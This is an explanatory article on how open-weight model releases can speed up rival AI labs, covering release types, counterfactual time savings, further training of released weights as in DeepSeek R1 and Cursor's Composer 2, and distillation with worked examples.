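# How an open model release can speed up a rival AI lab

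## What does a model release contain, and when does it speed up a rival?

In an open model release, a developer publishes a trained AI model for other people to download and run. The core of the release is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which together with the model's code are enough to run it. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published weights, usually without the training data or the training code. The accurate name for this is an open-weight release. Many people call it "open source", but that term traditionally means that the data and code are published too. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by an industry analyst firm, counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some fashion.

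A developer's competitors can download its open models too. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so a rival lab (any other organisation that trains such models, in any country) could save a great deal of money by starting from somebody else's. Besides releasing weights, developers publish papers, sell access to models they keep private and advertise their test scores, and rivals follow all of it. Knowing how a model is made helps explain what the weights add.

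### How a language model is made

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these are called its output probabilities. To generate text, software picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reader therefore sees only the chosen tokens, not the probabilities.

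The developer begins with an architecture, meaning the network's layers, their sizes and how they are connected. Most leading models use some version of the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets the model draw on the relevant parts of the text so far, but developers still have many choices to make within that design. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published nearly everything about it. In three out of every four layers, its developers limited attention to the most recent 4,096 tokens, partly to keep down the cost of running the model (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

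Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses. Some set the network's shape, and others control training, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. Good values can be hard to guess. The Olmo team trained its 32-billion-weight model at twice the peak learning rate of its 7-billion-weight model. The team calls this choice unintuitive, though the larger model also processed twice as much text per step, which partly compensates for the higher rate.

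Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Olmo 3 used far fewer. The main run of its 32-billion-parameter model covered 5.5 trillion tokens in about 45 days, on at most 1,024 chips. Two short stages followed, one using data rich in maths and code and the other using data rich in long documents. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length.

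All later training is post-training. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm are correct, such as the answer to a maths problem. Post-training took the Olmo team about nine days. Theory offers little guidance at this stage, so the team ran each step several times at different settings and kept the best result.

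Throughout this process, developers evaluate the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. They use the results first to choose between data mixtures and settings, and later to advertise the finished model.

Every stage produces something that a developer can publish or keep. The institute released Olmo 3's training text, code, logs, test suite, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved throughout the process). *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, lists 17 such components. Its lowest grade requires the architecture, the final weights, the scores and some documentation. The higher grades also require training code, and only the highest requires the datasets.

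The whole Olmo run took 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at the rental price the team assumes. That figure covers carrying out a training recipe, which is the data mixture, training settings, order of stages and engineering methods that produce a model. It leaves out the work of finding the recipe, which the team did beforehand on models of 7 billion weights or fewer. A lab that wants to catch up thus has to pay for both the research and the run. Published weights give it the result of a run that someone else has already done, while a description of the recipe helps mostly with the research.

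### Six channels

Call each distinct way in which something published helps a rival lab a channel. Six are worth keeping apart.

1. Weights to train further. The rival downloads the model and carries on training it, and so skips most of the cost of the original run.
2. Outputs to learn from. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Bengio and colleagues point out that it works even when the teacher's weights are private.
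3. Architecture and hyperparameters. The rival copies a design that works instead of testing alternatives.
4. The training recipe. The rival learns which data, stages and methods paid off, and perhaps which did not.
5. Evaluation targets. Published scores show a rival where it is behind, and *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve more in the test categories where they trail the best competitor.
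6. An existence proof: a demonstration that a capability can be reached, whether or not it shows how. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* dates the first model better than OpenAI's GPT-3 to seven months after GPT-3's publication, and the first equally good open one to 23 months, though dates alone cannot show what prompted either.

Only the first of these obviously requires published weights. Paid access can be enough for the second, a good paper for the third and fourth, and a press release with a table of scores for the last two.

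Labs also borrow in smaller ways that don't fit a single item on the list. Olmo 3's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, derives from one of OpenAI's. The Olmo team also used 23,000 scores from 70 open-weight models to group benchmarks that measure similar skills. Other organisations had paid to train most of those models.

### What developers publish

Openness comes in degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges access to AI systems in six levels:

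- fully closed, where outsiders may not even know that the system exists
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access through a website or app
- access through an API, an interface that lets customers' own software send requests to the model
- downloadable
- fully open, with the data and code included

A model can move along this scale, as GPT-2 did in 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld it and then released it in four sizes over nine months. A model can also fall between levels. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their training data. At the top of the scale, the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI accepts sufficiently detailed information about the data in place of the data itself, but *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes this as still contested.

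The six levels mostly rank access to the model, but a rival lab may get much of its help from documents. Solaiman treats these separately, listing the training settings and a paper on the training process among the components that help others replicate a system. The usual document is the technical report, in which a developer describes a model and, in widely varying detail, how the model was made. *The Model Openness Framework* does not require a technical report to include enough detail to reproduce the model, and *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) judges that the information companies release with their models is typically insufficient for that.

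Publications fall into four kinds, depending on whether the developer releases the weights and how much it explains.

A developer can publish a model's weights with a report. Olmo 3 is the extreme case, with its data and training code released too. More often those stay private, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that outsiders can then repurpose the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

A lab can publish weights with little documentation. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that a model may be open even when information about how it was made is not. A rival can still run the model and train it further. It can also see the basic architecture, because running a model requires knowing how its layers fit together. But it lacks an account of how the weights were produced.

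A lab can publish a report without releasing the model's weights. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020, describing the model in a paper and offering access only through an API. Such a paper gives a rival a design to follow, but the rival must still pay for its own training run.

A release can also consist of only an announcement or paid access. GPT-4 is an example. OpenAI published a technical report for it, but the report mostly presents benchmark results and withholds the architecture, model size, hardware, data and training method. A document's label is therefore a poor guide to what kind of publication it is. Paid access can still leak details. Solaiman mentions that outsiders used testing software on OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind it.

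One kind of release often turns into another. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after a model appears, while American developers have frequently taken a hundred days or more, when they publish them at all. Until then, a rival has the announcement, the scores, and perhaps a paper and paid access. The weights can speed up a rival's work only after they are published.

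A lab that downloads a model also needs the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end chips, which together cost about $200,000 before the price of the servers, and that DeepSeek-V3 needs about $256,000 worth of chips. Many university groups can't afford that, but it is a minor expense for a lab that trains its own large models. Licences could matter more to such a lab, since some, including the one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, require a separate agreement above a revenue threshold. Lambert says that many of these terms have never come before a court.

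### The counterfactual test

A release speeds up a rival only if the rival would otherwise have been slower. The counterfactual is what the rival would have had, and when, if the item in question had not been published. Nobody observes it, but it can at least be written down precisely. Let T(S) be the time a particular rival needs to reach a particular capability when the developer publishes the set of items S. What the weights add to a report is then

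T(report) − T(report and weights).

How much a release speeds up a rival depends on which capability the rival wants. If it only wants to offer its customers a model as good as the released one, it can download that model and, if the licence permits, be done within days. Suppose instead that it wants to train a better model and faces the following times, which are invented for illustration.

| What the developer publishes | Months until the rival has a better model (invented) |
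|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| The report only | 12 |
| The weights only | 10 |
| The report and the weights | 9 |

Releasing only the weights saves the rival eight months, and releasing only the report saves six. These savings overlap, so they can't be added together. Releasing both saves nine months rather than 14, because a rival with the weights can work out, or no longer needs, much of what it would have learned from the report. If the report is public anyway, releasing the weights saves only three more months.

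How much the weights helped therefore depends on what else would have been public. If a developer will publish its report anyway and is deciding whether to add the weights, the relevant figure is three months. If the alternative was to publish nothing, the relevant figure is the nine months for the whole release.

The time saved by different routes does not add up, even when the routes are independent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long an actor denied access to a model takes to obtain an adequate substitute, whether through its own development, theft, distillation or another lab's release. The actor waits only until the first route succeeds. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of success per month, the expected wait is one divided by the sum of their success rates. If one route takes 12 months on average, adding a second equally fast route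 cuts the expected wait to six months, and adding a third cuts it only to four. An actor with many routes therefore gains little from one more. This is the counterpart to Commey's main claim, that withholding a model delays only those who lack another way to get a comparable one.

Commey writes about attackers and defenders rather than competing labs. The assumption of independence is also strong, because a lab that is short of chips will be slow on most routes at once.

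Some items save a rival more together than the sum of what they save separately. Solaiman and colleagues observe that published code is largely unrunnable if it depends on software libraries that only certain organisations have. Publishing only the code or only the libraries might save a rival nothing, while publishing both might save it weeks of work. Whether two channels overlap or reinforce each other therefore has to be settled case by case.

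The baseline of "nothing published" means only that this developer has published nothing about this model. The rival still has its own staff, the open research literature and whatever other labs have released, and an earlier open model of similar quality may already have cut the 18 months. Bengio and colleagues make the same comparison for harm and call it marginal risk, meaning how much a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that small increases can compound over successive releases even when each looks acceptable alone. A developer's lead could shrink in the same way, since each open model might save rivals only a few weeks beyond the one before it, but a long run of such models could save them years.

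## What can a rival build by training the released weights further?

A developer training a model from scratch starts with random weights. A lab that has downloaded a released model can start with its weights instead, train them with the same kind of algorithm on data of its own choosing, and change the model as much or as little as it likes. How much the lab saves depends on what kind of further training it does and how much of it it needs.

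### Five ways to continue

Continued pretraining is more pretraining on different text. A lab that wants a better programming model might train the released model on several hundred billion tokens of code. The lab skips the general pretraining run, but it still needs a large supply of good text and a cluster that can hold the whole model. Heavy training on one kind of text can also make the model lose some of what it learned from other kinds, so the lab needs some caution.

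A standard approximation gives the cost:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights (also called parameters) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, makes a good worked example. It is a mixture of experts, which means that its layers contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining therefore took about

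6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Pretraining DeepSeek's V3 took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, where a GPU hour is one AI chip used for one hour. That comes to $360,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes, $2 per GPU hour. A rival with similar chips and equally efficient software could train V3 on another trillion tokens for about 7% of the original pretraining cost.

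Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. DeepSeek fine-tuned six models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples, going through them two or three times. One of DeepSeek's own models had written most of the examples, so this was also distillation. Assuming the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, three passes would come to 12 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what V3 went through in pretraining. Getting good examples is the expensive part. The lab must also find suitable settings for each base model. DeepSeek's starting learning rate, for example, was five times as high for the smallest of the six models as for the largest.

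In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and the algorithm makes the better answers more likely. DeepSeek also ran this on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. At every step it drew 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and each answer could run to 32,768 tokens, so a single step could generate almost 17 million tokens. A rival lab using this method needs questions whose answers a program can check and a lot of computing power to generate attempts, but it doesn't have to write example answers. It also needs a base model that already solves some of the questions, because if all 16 answers to a question fail, they earn the same reward and the algorithm doesn't make any of them more likely than the others.

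Pruning turns a large model into a smaller one. The lab removes the parts of the network that contribute least, such as whole layers or some of the units within each layer, then trains what remains to recover the lost quality, often by having it imitate the original. Nvidia made its Minitron models this way in 2024, starting from a larger model of its own. A pruned model takes as much compute per token to train as any other model of its size, so the lab saves compute only if it needs fewer tokens. Suppose a lab prunes a model to 8 billion weights and retrains it on 200 billion tokens, where a model of that size trained from scratch would need 10 trillion (both token counts are invented). By the formula, retraining the pruned model takes 9.6 × 10²¹ operations, while training from scratch takes 4.8 × 10²³, fifty times as many. The pruned model will usually be somewhat weaker than the original,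 so pruning is more useful to a rival that wants a range of cheap small models than to one that wants to overtake the developer.

A lab can also go the other way and convert a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture of experts. Most of a dense model's weights sit in its feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. The lab makes several copies of each block, treats the copies as experts and adds a router. At first this changes nothing. If the router gives expert i a share gᵢ of the result, the layer outputs

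g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

Since the experts are identical copies and the shares add up to one, the sum is E(x), the output of the original block. The copies diverge only as they receive different tokens during further training.

If a lab makes eight copies of these blocks, a dense model with 7 billion weights, 5 billion of them in the blocks, becomes a model with 42 billion. The router picks two copies per token, so the model uses 12 billion weights at a time. The lab gets a much larger model without a fresh pretraining run, but it needs six times the memory to hold the model, and each token takes about 1.7 times as much compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* warns that an uneven load can lead to routing collapse, in which the router keeps choosing the same few experts. To counter this, DeepSeek lowers the selection score of overloaded experts after each training step and raises it for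 underused ones. Several of the largest open models, including V3, are already mixtures of experts, so this conversion is mainly useful for smaller dense models.

### How much of the work the base carries

DeepSeek has published separate GPU-hour figures for the two stages of one such project. Its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, starts from V3's base model and adds mostly reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* says that public discussion often confused the two stages.

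| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| R1: reinforcement learning for a preliminary model, R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.20 million |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $0.08 million |

Training the base model, V3, took 2,783,000 chip-hours, or 95% of the total for R1. The R1 stage took the other 147,000, which is about 12 days on the 512 chips DeepSeek used for it. Training V3 on the same 512 chips, at the same efficiency, would have taken 226 days. A lab with that many chips that wanted a model like R1, and knew how to do the last stage, would save more than seven months of computing by downloading V3.

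Like the Olmo 3 figure, these figures cover only the final runs. They leave out DeepSeek's earlier research and trial experiments for V3 and its preparatory work on a smaller model for R1. *DeepSeek Debates*, from the commercial analyst firm SemiAnalysis, says the V3 total also leaves out the cost of owning the hardware. It says that one component of V3, a memory-saving form of attention, took several months to develop. A rival that downloads V3 benefits from that research without paying for it, so the weights are worth more than the run cost. But the rival will have failed experiments of its own, and will probably need more than 147,000 hours for its version of the R1 stage.

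### Cursor's Composer 2

The base model accounts for a much smaller share of the final model when the second lab trains for longer. The best-documented commercial case is Composer 2, a programming model that the American company Cursor launched in March 2026. Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active per token.

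Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention this. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer intercepted Cursor's network traffic within hours and found Kimi's name in it. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it had access to the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

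Cursor then described the training in detail in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team first compared open base models, including Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. It tested their knowledge of programming libraries, how well they kept track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. It ignored scores on agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning can drastically change the abilities they measure. DeepSeek did best at tracking files and predicting code. Kimi did best on library knowledge, with 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. Cursor chose Kimi for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems.

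If Moonshot had kept K2.5 private, Cursor could have started from either of the other two candidates and might have lost only a little quality or efficiency. So the release of K2.5 alone may have saved Cursor little, although open releases together saved it an entire pretraining run. Moonshot could also have licensed the weights to Cursor privately, as companies do with other software, but publication made it easy for Cursor to compare the candidates before committing to one.

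Cursor trained the model in two main phases. It first continued pretraining on a mixture of mostly code, using most of the compute on sequences of about 32,000 tokens before extending the length to 256,000 and finishing with a short round of fine-tuning on programming tasks. In the second phase, the model attempted large numbers of realistic programming jobs and received rewards for good solutions. Each attempt needed its own complete development environment, and Cursor built a platform that can run hundreds of thousands of these at once, since neither the environments nor the platform came with Kimi's weights.

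The gains vary widely between tests. In the table below, the first number is the score in Cursor's own agent software, and the number in brackets is the score the model's developer reported.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 66.5 (75.1) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 76.8 |

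Composer 2 improves by far the most on CursorBench, which Cursor assembled from its own engineers' work sessions and runs in the same software it used to train the model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists mostly of isolated bug fixes, Composer 2 barely beats the score that Moonshot reports for the unmodified Kimi model. Cursor's extra training mainly produced a specialist for its own product. That gives Cursor a real commercial advantage, but the scores don't show that Composer 2 is a better general model than Kimi, and Cursor wasn't trying to build one.

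Few firms say how much of a model they inherited, but Cursor has given figures for compute. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor released Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi checkpoint, in May 2026 and puts its own share of that model's compute at 85%.

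| Model | Base | Share of compute in the base | Base compute ÷ added compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 95% (in GPU hours) | 19 |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | about 25% | 0.33 |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | about 15% | 0.18 |

If Cursor had trained an equivalent base model itself, at the same cost as Moonshot, its compute bill would have been about a third higher for Composer 2 and about 18% higher for Composer 2.5. For a lab repeating the R1 stage, training the base model too would have raised the bill twentyfold. The relative saving from using another lab's pretraining shrinks as labs put more compute into reinforcement learning.

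Cursor's percentages warrant caution. Robinson gave the first one while critics were accusing the company of passing off a Chinese model as its own, so Cursor had an incentive to report a high share for itself. The percentages also depend on whether Cursor counts the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, which can be a large part of the total. And share of compute is a poor measure of contribution to the result. Without a base model, Cursor's three quarters of the compute would have achieved almost nothing, because a network with random weights almost never solves a programming task and so almost never earns a reward.

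The speed is easier to judge, because Moonshot's paper on Kimi K2.5 dates from February 2026 and Cursor was selling a model built on Kimi K2.5 in March. Two months later, Composer 2.5 raised the Terminal-Bench score from 61.7 to 69.3 and the SWE-bench Multilingual score from 73.7 to 79.8, again by Cursor's own measurements. As some outside evidence, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Composer 2.5 ranked third on a coding-agent index run by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Further training can evidently improve a good base model a lot, at least in coding.

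### Does the base limit the result?

Two base models of the same size can respond very differently to reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compares Qwen-2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion weights, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more. Its answers already showed useful habits, such as checking a result or going back when an approach fails. Llama's answers mostly lacked these habits, and reinforcement learning can only reward a habit that appears in some of the attempts.

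The researchers then trained Llama on text selected to contain these habits, and afterwards reinforcement learning improved it about as much as it had improved Qwen. This suggests that the habits caused the difference, so a rival with a mediocre base model may be able to repair the model with continued pretraining. The experiments used only small models and one kind of puzzle, so it is unclear how well this would work for programming or research.

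Cursor ran a related experiment on a 30-billion-weight Qwen coding model. The team continued its pretraining with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted Cursor's code better after fine-tuning also earned higher rewards. Three versions of one model can't establish a general law, but the result, like that of the puzzle experiment, suggests that what a model has learned before reinforcement learning affects how much it gains from it.

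Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at solutions it could already find. They look at best-of-K, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of K attempts succeeds. If training only makes known solutions more frequent, the average score should rise while best-of-K stays about the same. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* finds that both rose and concludes that the model began to reach correct solutions it had not reached before.

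That conclusion may be too strong, because a best-of-K score can rise a lot without the model learning anything that was strictly out of its reach. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts therefore has a best-of-16 score of 1.6%. If training raises p to one in ten, the score rises to 81%, yet the base model would almost certainly have found the solution within 5,000 attempts. This may hardly matter to a rival, since customers have no use for a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts but might use one that succeeds once in ten. But where p is close to zero, reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reinforce, and the lab needs a better base model or more pretraining.

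VentureBeat suggests that Cursor passed over OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b because the model uses only 5.1 billion weights per token and responds poorly to heavy retraining. This is plausible, but it is the writer's interpretation of Cursor's choice, and he cites the model's reputation among developers rather than a test.

### Where the saving runs out

A lab that already has a better model gains little from training released weights further. In Cursor's tests, GPT-5.4 led Kimi K2.5 by 19 points on Terminal-Bench, so OpenAI would have started from a weaker model if it had built on Kimi. It also couldn't have combined the two, because networks of different shapes have no matching weights to average or swap. Such a lab might still use open models for cheap experiments, as Cursor did when it tested its recipe on the small Qwen model.

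The number of labs with nothing to gain from building on a released model changes with each release. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests but trailed Claude Fable 5. If those tests are fair, only a few developers had nothing to gain from using K3 as a starting point.

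The next obstacle is the model's size. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Training a model takes much more memory than running it. In a common setup, the lab stores about 16 bytes for every weight: two copies of the weight at different precisions, its latest adjustment and two running averages. Kimi K2.5 would therefore need 16.6 terabytes, or 208 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. K3 would need 44.8 terabytes, or 560 chips, plus memory for the text it is training on. A lab can reduce the requirement by using lower-precision numbers, or by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Cursor, however, updated all of Kimi's weights during reinforcement learning.

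A lab that builds on another developer's model also depends on that developer's future decisions. A new version may come with worse terms. Lambert lists GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model, while its successor GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion. The older weights remain available on the old terms, but they lose value as competitors move on to better ones.

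Finally, a lab can retrain other people's models for years without learning to pretrain one from scratch. It never has to choose an architecture, assemble an initial training mixture of many trillions of tokens, or find out which small experiments predict the behaviour of a large run. It still learns a good deal about large-scale training. For example, Cursor's engineers wrote their own low-level software for Nvidia's newest chips and found that a standard four-bit number format made reinforcement learning go off course until they modified it. Most of that would be useful in a pretraining run, but such a run requires more.

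Cursor is now training its own, much larger base model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, which has since bought Cursor. The new model is using ten times the total compute according to Cursor, or ten to twenty times according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. SpaceXAI is contributing one of the world's largest AI data centres and its experience of training models, while Cursor is contributing the programming data and training methods it developed while working on Kimi. The open base seems to have let Cursor postpone pretraining, the hardest part of making a model, until it had a competitive product and a partner that already knew how to do it.

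## What do weights add to learning from a model's outputs?

Cursor needed Kimi's weights because it trained them further. A lab with its own base model can keep that model and distill the released one into it, even if the two differ in size and design. The lab may not need the released model's weights, because the simplest kind of distillation requires only the teacher's output text, which many developers sell by the token.

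### Text and probabilities

To distil from text, a lab collects questions, has the teacher model answer them and fine-tunes the student model on the answers. At each position, the student has only the token that was sampled to imitate. A lab that has the teacher's weights can instead record the probability the teacher assigns to every token in the vocabulary and train the student to match those probabilities.

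Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the text so far is "She poured the milk into the".

| Next word | Teacher's probability, p | Student's probability, q | Push from the full probabilities | Push from the text "glass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| jug | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| sink | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sums over the vocabulary:

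KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here it comes to 0.66 + 0.12 − 0.18 = 0.60. It would be zero only if the two lists were identical. The lab adds it up over all the tokens in the training text and uses the total as the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

The last two columns show what a training step does. For every word, the model computes a score, called a logit, which the software converts into a probability. Training pushes each score up or down in proportion to the target probability minus q. The target is p when training uses the full list, but when it uses text, the target is 1 for the word the teacher wrote and 0 for the others. If the teacher wrote "glass", the step pushes "jug" down, even though the teacher rates "jug" higher than the student does.

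Over many samples such errors cancel. The teacher writes "glass" 60% of the time, "jug" 30% and "sink" 10%, and the average push over those samples is +0.4, +0.1 and −0.5, exactly what the full probabilities give in one step. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, says more generally that sampled text leads to the same objective as the full probabilities. So the probabilities make each example less noisy, but in the long run the student is trained toward the same target. They can still greatly reduce the number of samples needed. To estimate the 60% to within about five points from text alone, a lab would have to sample roughly a hundred continuations of that one sentence.

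### Having the teacher grade the student's text

The lab can also let the student write and have the teacher grade every token. The grade is ln p − ln q, which is positive when the teacher finds the word likelier than the student does. In the example, "glass" earns +1.10, "jug" +0.41 and "sink" −1.79. Since the student writes "sink" 60% of the time, its average grade is −0.77. That is the negative of the same divergence with the two models swapped:

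KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ q × ln(q / p) = 0.77

Raising the grades therefore brings the student closer to the teacher. This method is called on-policy distillation because the student trains on text it wrote itself, whereas off-policy distillation uses the teacher's text.

Whether the student trains on the teacher's text or its own matters because mistakes accumulate. Suppose the student departs from anything the teacher would write at one token in a thousand. A 5,000-token answer then has less than a 1% chance of containing no such departure, and after the first one the student is in a position for which the teacher's text gave it no examples. If the teacher grades text the student wrote, the student gets corrections in those positions. Thinking Machines Lab compares training on the teacher's text (off-policy training) to watching a grandmaster play, and training on the teacher's grades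 of the student's text (on-policy distillation) to having a coach grade each of your own moves. Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own text, but grades only the final result.

Grading, like reinforcement learning, can reward only what the student already writes at least sometimes. Labs therefore tend to train the student on the teacher's text first and then move on to grading. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence for Alibaba's six smaller Qwen3 models, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes it for small models that also process images.

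### How much a teacher saves

In *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek tested whether a lab does better by training its model on another model's outputs or by using reinforcement learning. It trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model, one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science problems, and the other only by fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had produced with R1.

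| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Fine-tuning on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school competition maths) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (easier maths problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The gap is widest on AIME, which has 30 problems a year. Even a 7-billion-weight Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's outputs scored 55.5, more than the model trained only with reinforcement learning, which is over four times its size. The base model also matters, since a 70-billion-weight Llama model trained on the same examples scored 70.0, slightly below the 32-billion-weight Qwen.

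But a lab could probably have done better than 47.0 without R1. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, scores 79.5 on AIME 2024 according to Yang and colleagues, so part of the gap may come from how DeepSeek ran its reinforcement learning. None of the students matched R1, which scores 79.8. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. This is to be expected, because the loss is lowest when the student behaves exactly like the teacher.

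All of R1's students learned from text. A rival could have bought the same kind of text from DeepSeek's paid service, so this experiment shows that a good teacher helps but gives little evidence of how much its weights add.

Alibaba's experiment is more direct evidence of what weights add, because it used the teacher's probabilities. Yang and colleagues took an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model that had already learned from a teacher's text, and compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on maths and code.

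| Training | AIME 2024 | Solved in at least one of 64 attempts | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 90.0 | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave a better score than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing. It also raised the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts, which reinforcement learning left unchanged. But that rise was 3.3 points, which is only one problem on a test of 30.

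The saving at this size is small in both money and time. At $2 per GPU hour, reinforcement learning cost about $36,000 and distillation $3,600. On the 512 chips DeepSeek used for R1, reinforcement learning would take 35 hours and distillation three and a half. A tenfold saving matters much more to a company like Cursor, which uses most of its compute for training after the base model, but only for tasks where it can find a teacher better than its own model. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training the teacher, which Alibaba had to pay but a rival that downloaded the teacher would not.

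Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment and compared on-policy distillation with more training on the teacher's text. Its student model, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 400,000 examples. Extrapolating from the earlier gains, the team estimated that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning would take about 2 million examples. On-policy distillation reached 70% with about 77,000 questions. The compute used, in operations, was as follows.

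| Route from 60% to 70% | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| More of the teacher's text (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

If somebody else has already published the teacher's text, a lab only has to train the student on it, and on-policy distillation takes about a ninth as much compute as that training. If the lab must generate the text itself, on-policy distillation takes about a thirtieth as much compute as generating the text and training on it. Grading takes the teacher less compute than writing because it can process a finished text in one pass but must write its own token by token. Both figures depend on the extrapolation holding. Thinking Machines also sells a training service on which customers can run this method.

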